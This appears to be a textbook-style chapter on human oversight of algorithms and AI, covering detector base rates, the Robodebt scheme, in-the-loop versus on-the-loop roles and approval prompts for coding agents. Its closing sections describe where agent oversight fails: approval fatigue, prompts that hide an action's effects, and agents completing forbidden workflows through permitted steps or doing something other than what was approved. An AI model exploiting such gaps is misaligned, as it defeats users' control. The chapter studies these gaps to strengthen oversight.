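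When a provider updates a system by replacing the underlying model, it makes a design decision. An authority that carries on as before makes a strategic one, because it has agreed to use a different system. Staff can also make strategic decisions without authorisation. For example, an office that starts using overpayment scores to choose which families to visit at home has given the software a new purpose, whereas a clerk who disregards the score for one family has made a tactical decision.

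### One detector, two settings

The setting can determine whether a system is useful at all. Take a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of the positive cases, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it leaves 95% of the negative cases alone. With a base rate p, the share of alarms that are correct is

PPV = 0.9 × p / (0.9 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

One organisation uses the detector where one case in ten is positive, and another where one in 200 is. Each has 20,000 cases.

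| | One in ten positive | One in 200 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 8% |
| Share of all cases classified correctly | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The design is the same in both settings, but in the second, staff open about twelve files for every real case they find. A buyer could miss this by looking at overall accuracy, shown in the last row, which is slightly higher in the second setting. Accuracy also counts the negative cases that the detector correctly leaves alone, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.5% in that setting.

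Most alarms are false when fewer than about one case in nineteen is positive. For 67% of alarms to be correct in the second setting, engineers would have to raise the specificity from 95% to about 99.8%, which means removing more than nineteen in twenty false alarms.

Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of alarms to be correct depends on the purpose. Twelve tests per discovery may be worthwhile if the second test is cheap and harmless and the disease is dangerous. If an alarm suspends a family's benefits, even 67% falls short of the authority's 80% threshold, which this detector reaches only where more than about 18% of claims are positive.

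The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they may change because the cases differ. The authority can check this, but doing so is expensive when positives are rare. To measure sensitivity on 100 positive cases, it would have to investigate about 20,000 random claims.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

An agency with an unreliable detector might justify keeping it by having a person review every alarm. Green (2021) criticizes this reasoning in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

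Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. In most of the research Green reviews, people defer to wrong recommendations and tend to make matters worse when they override an algorithm. Policies nevertheless treat overrides as a safeguard. Green argues that if officials distrust an algorithm enough to want staff to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it. If it ignores a factor that the decision requires, they should add that factor or stop using the algorithm.

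The objection to human oversight that matters most for strategic decisions is that promising it makes an unsuitable system look acceptable, so nobody asks whether the agency should use the system at all. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no use if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have passed anyway.

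Oversight also shifts blame to the people using the system. After facial recognition software led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind it blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they had deployed the software in the US city with the largest share of Black residents despite its known weaknesses in recognizing Black faces.

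Green would replace blanket oversight rules with a two-stage procedure. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights, does not suit the decision or is untrustworthy would be unacceptable regardless of oversight. Second, the agency would publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

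One objection is that human decisions may be worse than those of a flawed algorithm. Green cites research in which algorithms predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. The proposal partly allows for this, since it requires the algorithm to improve on human decisions, not to be faultless. But it places the burden of proof only on the new system, so a benefits office with careless investigators could continue as before without having to justify its methods.

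Defenders of human oversight can also argue that it might improve. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and some experiments found better results when people made a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's. Green mentions both and calls the limit of human oversight an open empirical question. This is a good reason to keep studying oversight, but it does not help an agency that has no evidence about its own oversight.

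Evidence about how well clerks in a particular office oversee a tool can come only from that office. An agency that must show that the oversight works before it may use the tool therefore cannot get this evidence by using the tool normally. It could instead run a trial in which clerks review flags but the agency does not act on them. Clerks may behave differently when nothing is at stake, but the trial would at least show how many flags they can review.

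Accuracy aside, people may also value a human reviewer because they want somebody to hear their side. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context. But a reviewer with eight minutes and no power to change the result offers people little chance to be heard and little of that judgement.

These replies do not refute Green's central point that a reviewer cannot make an unsuitable use suitable. They also do not show whether public approval would work better, and approval procedures can fail too, as they did in Australia.

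### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used a faulty calculation to claim money back from welfare recipients. The calculation used division, not machine learning, so a better model would not have fixed the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations.

Under Australian law, benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for longer periods, which the scheme spread evenly across fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then live on benefits with no earnings for the other half. If the employer lists the job as lasting all year, averaging turns the A$26,000 total into A$1,000 for every fortnight. The student then seems to have had undeclared earnings of A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits, and the system calculates a debt.

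The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces the idea for Robodebt to the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services, which was under pressure to do more reviews. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, obtained internal advice that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with it. That year, Human Services compared averaged debts with amounts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed.

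In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a brief that said the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee a month later did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask about the contradiction. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

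A pilot with 2,600 recipients followed in May and June 2015. About 60% did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed, and a recipient who did not respond would get a debt based on averaged income. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but a manager stopped it. The programme started on 1 July, and the online version followed a year later.

According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers had previously examined the file, talked to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to go online and explain the discrepancy themselves, for periods up to five years back. If they did not, the system averaged their income and raised the debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention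 in the calculation and notification of debts" during the first online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023).

The scheme's scale led to the removal of staff. The department had been reviewing about 20,000 discrepancies per financial year, and the scheme was to cover 866,857, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the aim was to make as many interventions in a week as the department usually made in a year. Once ministers had counted on the savings from that many interventions, it was not feasible for an officer to read each file.

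In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before any calculation based on averaging. But staff and software still used averaging, which was unlawful, in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years. This strongly supports Green's argument, because the system was still unfit for its purpose after a person had returned to the process.

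Nor was anyone required to stop the scheme when evidence emerged against it. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled averaging unlawful, but the department neither appealed nor stopped the practice. Officials at Social Services withheld their 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, who was investigating, and told him that the scheme was lawful. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General gave an opinion, and the scheme closed in June 2020.

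The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a Royal Commission before one was set up, estimated that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. The government had budgeted to save A$4.77 billion. It saved an estimated A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

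Green's procedure would have required a written justification, and Robodebt had one. The justification was misleading, and the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme could not tell. Publishing it might have helped, because welfare lawyers would probably have asked how the department meant to derive fortnightly incomes from annual figures. The Commission similarly recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation, and that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. One such cause must be the demand for savings, which made Robodebt's officials reluctant to pass on bad news.

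### Release decisions at AI companies

Developers of general-purpose models make two strategic decisions, first whether to let their own staff use a model and later whether to release it. Each step changes the setting, much as with the detector. The model itself may stay the same, but staff use gives it access to company code, and release lets millions of strangers give it instructions. A review before staff use matters because an AI company is the first deployer of its own models, and a model can do damage there before any customer sees it.

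The form of release also determines whether the company can withdraw the model later. If customers reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can shut it off. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies.

A developer can justify a release with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As in the first stage of Green's procedure, somebody has to argue for the use and supply evidence. The second stage is missing if the developer alone sets the standard, runs the tests and judges the result. To judge whether the standard is high enough, outsiders need to see the tests and the models that narrowly passed.

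Most of the strategic decision also remains open after a developer releases a model. The developer can rule out some purposes, but it does not know how rare a clinic's target condition is or how many minutes the clinic's staff will have for each alarm. The clinic has to answer these questions itself, whatever reviews the model has passed.

### The people who choose a system and the people who work with it

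The managers who choose a system are rarely the people who handle its cases. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) call the first group strategic decision-makers and the second practical decision-makers. Their main example is an employment service. A politician or senior official introduces an algorithm that recommends which job seekers should get training, and caseworkers in local offices make the final decision.

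The strategic decision-maker wants the algorithm A with the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

Here g measures how well the algorithm does its main job, each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in women's unemployment, and each weight w is how much that statistic matters. But F describes what happens if caseworkers follow the recommendations. If they may decide as they like, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that even when caseworkers may change only a small fraction of the recommendations, a strategic decision-maker who ignores those changes can pick the wrong algorithm.

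Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm whose worst-case score is highest. Suppose algorithm A would score 10 if every caseworker followed it, but only 6 after the worst changes they are allowed to make. Algorithm B would score 9 if followed and 8 after the worst changes. A cautious official would choose B because 8 is higher than 6. This rule assumes that caseworkers do as much damage as they are allowed to, so an official who has watched real caseworkers during a trial could make a less pessimistic estimate.

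In experiments without caseworkers, Tschiatschek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 506 records of Boston housing data, with penalties for decisions that depended on a district's share of Black residents or its property tax rate. They then asked which other weights for the two penalties would have led to almost the same decisions. Even when at most 1% of decisions (about five records) could differ, a wide range of weights did so. They conclude that a caseworker with very few overrides can blur the values that the strategic decision-maker intended. A less worrying reading is that the choice among these weights mattered little for most people in the data, since the decisions were nearly the same.

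In another test, they corrected a growing number of recommendations to match the true outcomes in the data, as an expert caseworker might. The fairness statistics got worse, which they attribute to bias in the data. So a caseworker who is right about each person can still work against a policy meant to change an old pattern.

Local offices can each treat two groups equally and still produce unequal results overall, so their decisions need coordination. In a made-up example, Groups A and B have 1,000 job seekers each. The north has 800 from Group A and 200 from Group B, and its office gives training to half of the job seekers in each group. The south has the reverse numbers, but its office has less money and trains only a tenth of each group. Overall, 42% of Group A get training, compared with 18% of Group B. No caseworker can see or close this gap. Someone with national figures has to notice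 it and either move money south or tell the offices the totals. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend giving caseworkers such running totals, along with a clear account of the values behind the system.

They worry mostly about practical decision-makers who frustrate a legitimate policy. With Robodebt the danger came from above, and staff had noticed it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with them. An official who treats every departure from the system as disobedience would miss such warnings. It is better to record overrides with their reasons and look for patterns, since a hundred clerks who reject the same sort of flag may be prejudiced or have found a fault.

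### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Somebody has to collect those reasons and have the authority to act on them. Research on keeping the organisation in the loop studies this and other arrangements around the individual user. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, places this research between studies of single workplaces and studies of society as a whole, and argues that work on human-centred AI has mostly neglected this middle level.

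Herrmann's material comes from two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a machine will need repair. Suppose the software warns that a pump is failing, but a technician finds nothing wrong. If the technician just closes the warning, the software will probably repeat it. For anything to improve, a specialist has to hear about the false alarm and adjust the rule, and the production planner has to know whether to stop the line next time. If the factory switches to a thicker liquid, someone must also tell the specialist, because the pump will sound different. The concept covers using the system, adapting it, doing the original work and responding to changes around it.

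Rules from management do not guarantee any of this. Herrmann observes that regulations take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, which also depends on habits and informal talk. A benefits authority can order its clerks to report suspicious flags, but if reporting takes ten minutes and clerks have only eight minutes for each claim, they will soon stop reporting.

Herrmann also describes a choice that is part of the original decision to deploy. An organisation can use only AI systems of proven reliability, or it can accept less reliable ones for efficiency and compensate with strict human oversight. The second option keeps people's skills in use but needs workers who trust the system neither too much nor too little. Green would want proof that they can do this before an agency starts using the system. Herrmann derives ten patterns for organising such work and presents them as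 possible variations, without claiming that any is best. Two industrial cases could hardly support a stronger claim. A factory that overlooks a warning about a pump can usually inspect it afterwards, whereas a benefits office may never learn which of its refusals were wrong.

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency genuinely consult frontline staff while a programme is still being designed, set up a process for managers to review and answer staff feedback, and have senior officials spend time in frontline service.

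## Tactical decisions: the human in the loop and the human on the loop

After the benefits authority has bought its software and staffed its review desk, it still has to handle individual claims. A clerk may have full control over a suspension, no say in it, or something in between. Engineers have long ranked such arrangements by how much the machine does alone.

### The scale of automation levels

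The best-known ranking comes from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It lists ten levels of automation, based on a scale Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. The list does not state what happens if the human does nothing, but each level implies the answer.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
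| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The computer acts |
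| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The computer acts |

The level of automation can differ between parts of a task. Parasuraman and colleagues separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The drone defence tracks the attacker and calculates crash zones by itself, so it is near the top of the scale for gathering and analysing information. Its choice of crash site is at level 5 or 6, depending on what it does when the operator does not respond.

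Baum and Laux (2026) object in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the scale treats the step from level 5 to level 6 like any other, though they do not reject the scale itself. That step is the only one in the table where the last column changes.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define the two human roles by cause and effect, comparing the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the human can prevent, change or override that output, or alter the process itself.

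More time or better training changes how well a clerk performs a role, but it doesn't turn a veto into an approval. Suppose the authority extends the clerk's time to object from ten days to a year. The clerk will read more files and stop more mistakes, but the software will still suspend payment on any file that nobody opens. If the software needs the clerk's approval, it can't suspend any payment without it, even if the clerk has only ten seconds per file and approves carelessly.

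When a supervisor on the loop steps in, the result for that output depends on a human action, as it would with a human in the loop. A clerk who has just vetoed a suspension may feel much like one who has just refused to approve it. The two roles differ in the outputs that nobody acts on, which take effect when the human is on the loop but not when the human is in it.

Requiring human approval can be less safe than allowing only a veto. If the drone operator faints, a system that needs approval lets the bomb reach the stadium, while a system that allows only a veto still brings the drone down at the site it has chosen.

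The definitions apply to one process at a time. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver has to confirm each lane change but can only override its choice of route. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. In an emergency stop the driver is too slow to intervene, but may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

Taking one process at a time also helps with a case that the definitions, read literally, don't cover. Suppose software settles clear claims alone and refers doubtful ones to a clerk. The clerk is not in the loop, because the software produces some outputs without the clerk, and not on the loop, because it produces none for the referred claims until the clerk acts. Treating the referred claims as a separate process solves this, because the clerk is in the loop for that process. Similarly, if any of five clerks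 can approve a claim, no particular clerk is necessary, so "a human" has to mean whoever is filling the role.

Other writers use the terms more loosely. Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Dimensional Development and Deployment Framework for Hybrid Intelligence*, place a human on the loop when a heavily automated process could fail badly enough that a human needs to judge its output, and in the loop when the human contributes judgement continuously throughout the task. An officer who must approve each finished output could be on the loop by their description, but Baum and Laux would place that officer in the loop. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply "human-in-the-loop" to everything from approving an AI system's action to monitoring it. The quickest way to identify an arrangement, whatever its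 label, is to find out what the system does when nobody responds.

### Supervision during, after and in advance

A person on the loop does not have to be watching when the system acts. Baum and Laux call supervision synchronous if the person watches the system as it works and can step in at once. In asynchronous supervision, the person reviews the system's actions at intervals, such as through daily logs or weekly audits, and changes how the system treats later cases. In anticipatory supervision, the person sets limits before the system acts, such as a ban on suspending payments to any household with a newborn child.

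Supervision is synchronous if the supervisor can still stop a decision before it takes effect, however long the delay. If the software collects suspensions all week and puts them into effect on Friday, a clerk who reviews the batch on Thursday is supervising synchronously. A clerk who reads the list an hour after the payments have stopped is supervising asynchronously. That clerk may find a wrongly suspended family and restore its money, but only by making a new decision after the harm has begun.

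Reviewing past decisions can reveal faults that appear only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, for example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer watches for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, a hospital officer uses patients' reports to insist on retraining.

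Anticipatory supervision is hard to tell apart from design because every design choice also limits what a system can do later. Baum and Laux count a rule as supervision if it applies to a system already in operation, suits a particular setting, and can be revised in light of results. A choice that nobody can revise during the system's life is design.

Baum and Laux treat revisability as the most important of these tests, but it excludes very little because providers can update nearly all software. For example, the threshold in the benefits software is a design decision because of what it determines, but a manager who studies the results each month and adjusts it is also doing what they call anticipatory supervision. If nobody looks at the results, being able to change the threshold does not amount to supervision. Setting a threshold for all claims is also not tactical in the sense used here,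 whereas telling an AI system to leave the live database alone during this afternoon's task is.

### Judging with the machine or through it

Two people with the same power over a system can differ in where their judgement comes from. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement without the system. If so, human and machine are complementary. If not, they form what Baum and Laux call hybrid intelligence. This distinction is separate from the person's causal role, so there are four combinations. The examples below are Baum and Laux's.

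| | Independent judgement | Machine-dependent judgement |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a reoffending score alongside the rest of the case | A surgeon sees tissue boundaries and risk zones through an AI-generated overlay |
| On the loop | An operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and camera feeds | An intensive-care clinician has learned from a warning system which patients look to be in danger |

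The clinician's position is the most worrying. The clinician can override the warning system but has learned to assess risk as the system does. If the system has never detected a certain rare complication, the clinician may miss it too, and so would not know to override the system.

Even the judge may be less independent than the table suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a high risk score can anchor a judge, making them notice the facts that agree with the score.

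The words "in principle" also make the test too easy to pass. The drone operator had seconds to decide and knew only what the system displayed. The operator's judgement still counts as independent under the test, because the operator could in principle have found out about the garden party by phoning the kindergarten.

### Sign-off, silence and rubber stamps

An official is in the loop if no suspension can take effect without their signature. This is true even if the official signs 200 suspensions in a morning without reading any of them.

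Suppose a supervisor reads every suspension, finds them all correct and does nothing. If the software does not need the supervisor's agreement, this supervision has not changed any output. Baum and Laux still count it as valuable, because the supervisor would have stopped a faulty suspension. But until something goes wrong, an employer cannot tell from the records whether the supervisor is alert or asleep. The employer could find out by adding a few known errors to the suspensions the supervisor reviews.

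A person who rubber-stamps decisions is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They conclude that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. This conclusion depends partly on their definition, since most people would also call it oversight when an officer reduces risk by reading each file and refusing the bad ones before they go through. Baum and Laux can still count this officer as an overseer, because they allow one person to be both in the loop and on the loop.

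They do see a practical danger in the combination, since someone who has to keep the files moving is part of the process and may lack the distance to judge it. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring. A manager has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system's ranking, but may be able to correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Where no second person can watch each case, Baum and Laux suggest that an independent reviewer examine the overall pattern, or that the software show operators where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

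### Feedback

People also influence a system during use by giving it feedback. A clerk can mark a flag as wrong, supply the correct income or give a reason for an override. Even a plain approval becomes feedback if the system records it and somebody uses the record.

The effect may be immediate if the system learns continuously, or come months later, when the provider next retrains the model. Feedback can also work without machine learning, as with the false alarm about the pump.

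Feedback about an error does not correct the case that prompted it. Suppose a clerk marks the suspension of a family's payments as mistaken in March and the provider retrains the model in June. The software may then treat similar families correctly, but this family goes without money until somebody orders the payment. If the interface has only a "report error" button, clerks may think that pressing it also restores the payments. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who takes two separate steps, first overriding the output for the patient and then reporting the pattern to people who can change the system.

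Cheng and Cheng propose using feedback to decide how much human involvement a system needs. If people keep approving similar actions, the organisation might safely automate them, while frequent overrides might call for tighter limits or a better model. This works only if people approve actions because they judge them acceptable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Suppose 2% of an assistant's actions are wrong, and a tired reviewer blocks a quarter of those and approves everything else. The log then shows 99.5% approval. A manager who takes the other 0.5% as the error rate will underestimate it by a factor of four, and may remove the reviewer as a result.

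### When a veto helps

A reviewer with a veto can correct the AI's errors but can also spoil its correct outputs. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, r the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The errors that remain make up e(1 − r) of all outputs, and the new errors make up (1 − e)w. The final error rate is therefore

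E = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)w

If the AI errs in 8% of cases (e), and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors (r) but spoils 5% of its correct outputs (w), then in 1,000 cases the AI makes 80 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 32 and leaves 48. The reviewer also spoils 46 of the 920 correct outputs, which brings the total to 94 errors, or 9.4%. The organisation would have done better without the veto, even though the reviewer is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

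The veto helps only if E is smaller than e, which simplifies to

r / w > (1 − e) / e

With e = 8%, the right-hand side is 11.5, but the reviewer's ratio is only 8. To be useful, the reviewer would have to correct more than 57.5% of the errors or spoil fewer than about 3.5% of the correct outputs.

The same reviewer does well or badly depending on how good the AI is.

| AI error rate | Ratio r/w needed | Final error rate with this reviewer |
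|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 16.0% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 9.4% |
| 2% | 49 | 6.1% |

When the AI's error rate is below about 11%, this reviewer causes more errors than they prevent, and at 2% the veto triples the number of errors. An organisation that upgrades its software but keeps its review procedure can therefore lose much of the gain in accuracy.

Counting overrides will not reveal the problem. The reviewer in the 8% example overrides 78 outputs in 1,000, which seems close to ideal because the AI makes 80 errors, but 46 of those overrides are mistakes. If the provider trains the next version on these overrides, that version will learn from more wrong corrections than right ones.

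The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an AI error is k times as bad as a wrong override, the required ratio falls to (1 − e)/(ke). With k = 10 it is 1.15, so the reviewer with a ratio of 8 is well worth having. Also, r must include only errors that the reviewer corrects. A drone operator who vetoes the park but sends the wreckage into a crowded car park has noticed an error without correcting it.

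Reviewers are more useful when they see the cases the software is likely to get wrong. If the software refers only claims on which it is wrong 30% of the time, the required ratio is about 2.3. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to select cases, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the system acts alone, and otherwise a human chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people and the system were more accurate together when people had to choose from the set than when they could answer outside it.

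A helpful veto may still fall short of what an organisation wants. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which human and AI together do better than either alone. The formula compares the pair only with the AI, so it cannot establish synergy. If the pair errs in 7% of cases and the AI alone in 8%, the veto helps, but an employee who would err in only 6% of cases alone should work without the AI.

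### Enough time to act

A reviewer can correct an error only before the output takes effect. Within that time, he or she has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, choose a response and carry it out:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) ≤ T

T is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which an intervention can change the outcome.

Suppose T is 40 seconds for the drone defence. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the proposed crash site, 15 to find out what is there, 8 to choose another and 2 to enter it. These steps take 28 seconds, which leaves 12 to spare.

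If a second drone appears at the same moment and the operator deals with them in turn, the second decision is ready after 56 seconds, 16 seconds too late to veto anything, even though the veto button still works. If the second drone had appeared 20 seconds after the first, its deadline would have been at 60 seconds, and the operator would have met it as long as switching between drones took less than 4 seconds. Whether one person can supervise several drones therefore depends more on how close together they appear than on how many appear in a day.

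Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, recommend putting a human in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They consider a human on the loop appropriate where human decisions may be too slow and not every action needs approval. This lets the system act faster because it doesn't wait for approval, and it makes sense when a supervisor can safely ignore most outputs. But deciding whether to veto a particular output takes the same four steps as deciding whether to approve it, so an operator who is too slow to approve a crash site responsibly is also too slow to veto it responsibly.

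Some actions leave no time for a human in the loop or on the loop. Hobbs and Li describe a conventional automatic system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. To avoid disturbing the mission, the system waits until after a human pilot would have reacted, which leaves no time for anyone to review the manoeuvre. Any human control has to come from limits and settings chosen beforehand.

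### What an effective supervisor needs

Supervisors need more than time. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective supervisor, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or objections that the workplace routinely ignores. An unattractive option, such as stopping a whole production line, is still a real one. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about the risk and how to avert it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and follow through, which becomes difficult after a sleepless night or in a job so dull that anyone's mind would normally wander. Someone can have all three and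 still lack fitting intentions. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions might understand the system perfectly and use the override to keep out well-ranked applicants of colour.

Some working conditions both help and hinder oversight. People who have to give a reason for every override may pay more attention, but Sterz and colleagues note that supervisors may also leave a wrong output alone if overriding it means filing a report they would struggle to justify.

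Gaube and colleagues break the requirements down differently. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the supervisor must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the supervisor must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible in the circumstances. Separating the three monitoring requirements helps to identify the right remedy. The drone operator's screen contained nothing about a garden party, so training the operator to read the screen better would not have helped. If the screen had shown the party in small type among thirty other notices, a clearer layout might have been enough.

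The two accounts also measure success differently. Sterz and colleagues assess the supervisor, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The reviewer who raised the error rate from 8% to 9.4% may have been powerful, alert and well-meaning. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this reviewer did not know enough, but an employer could discover this only by measuring the results.

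Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues also warn that supervisors who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, which would lower r over the years even if the system stayed the same.

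### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI agents are systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Coding agents often ask the user to approve these actions one by one, and Anthropic's Claude Code originally did so by default. The agent then has to wait for the user's decision before each action, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

As users gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action to interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Some clearly were, since 32%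 supplied missing context or corrections, but another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching may also take attention away from approving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that those who watch the output and interrupt when needed read approval requests less closely.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a separate test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have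 been less careful than usual, but the decline within a session is what one would expect if self-control wears out.

In the veto formula, r is then 13.6%. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, they stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 3,000 harmless ones. The prompts therefore cause more errors than they prevent. But refusing a harmless command usually wastes only a minute or two, while a dangerous one might delete a customer database, so the prompts could still be worthwhile. They remain a weak safeguard, because about 86 dangerous commands get through.

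Part of the problem is that the prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who agrees to it has approved whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

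Even a prompt that described its own effects perfectly could mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, an agent might copy customer names into a report, shorten the report an hour later, and then ask to publish it. The user sees a request to publish a short report and has no reason to think of the names. The paper also cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

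Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the purpose of the work and usually comes at a natural pause, so users probably understand it better and have more time to think. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly suggests having agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before they begin.

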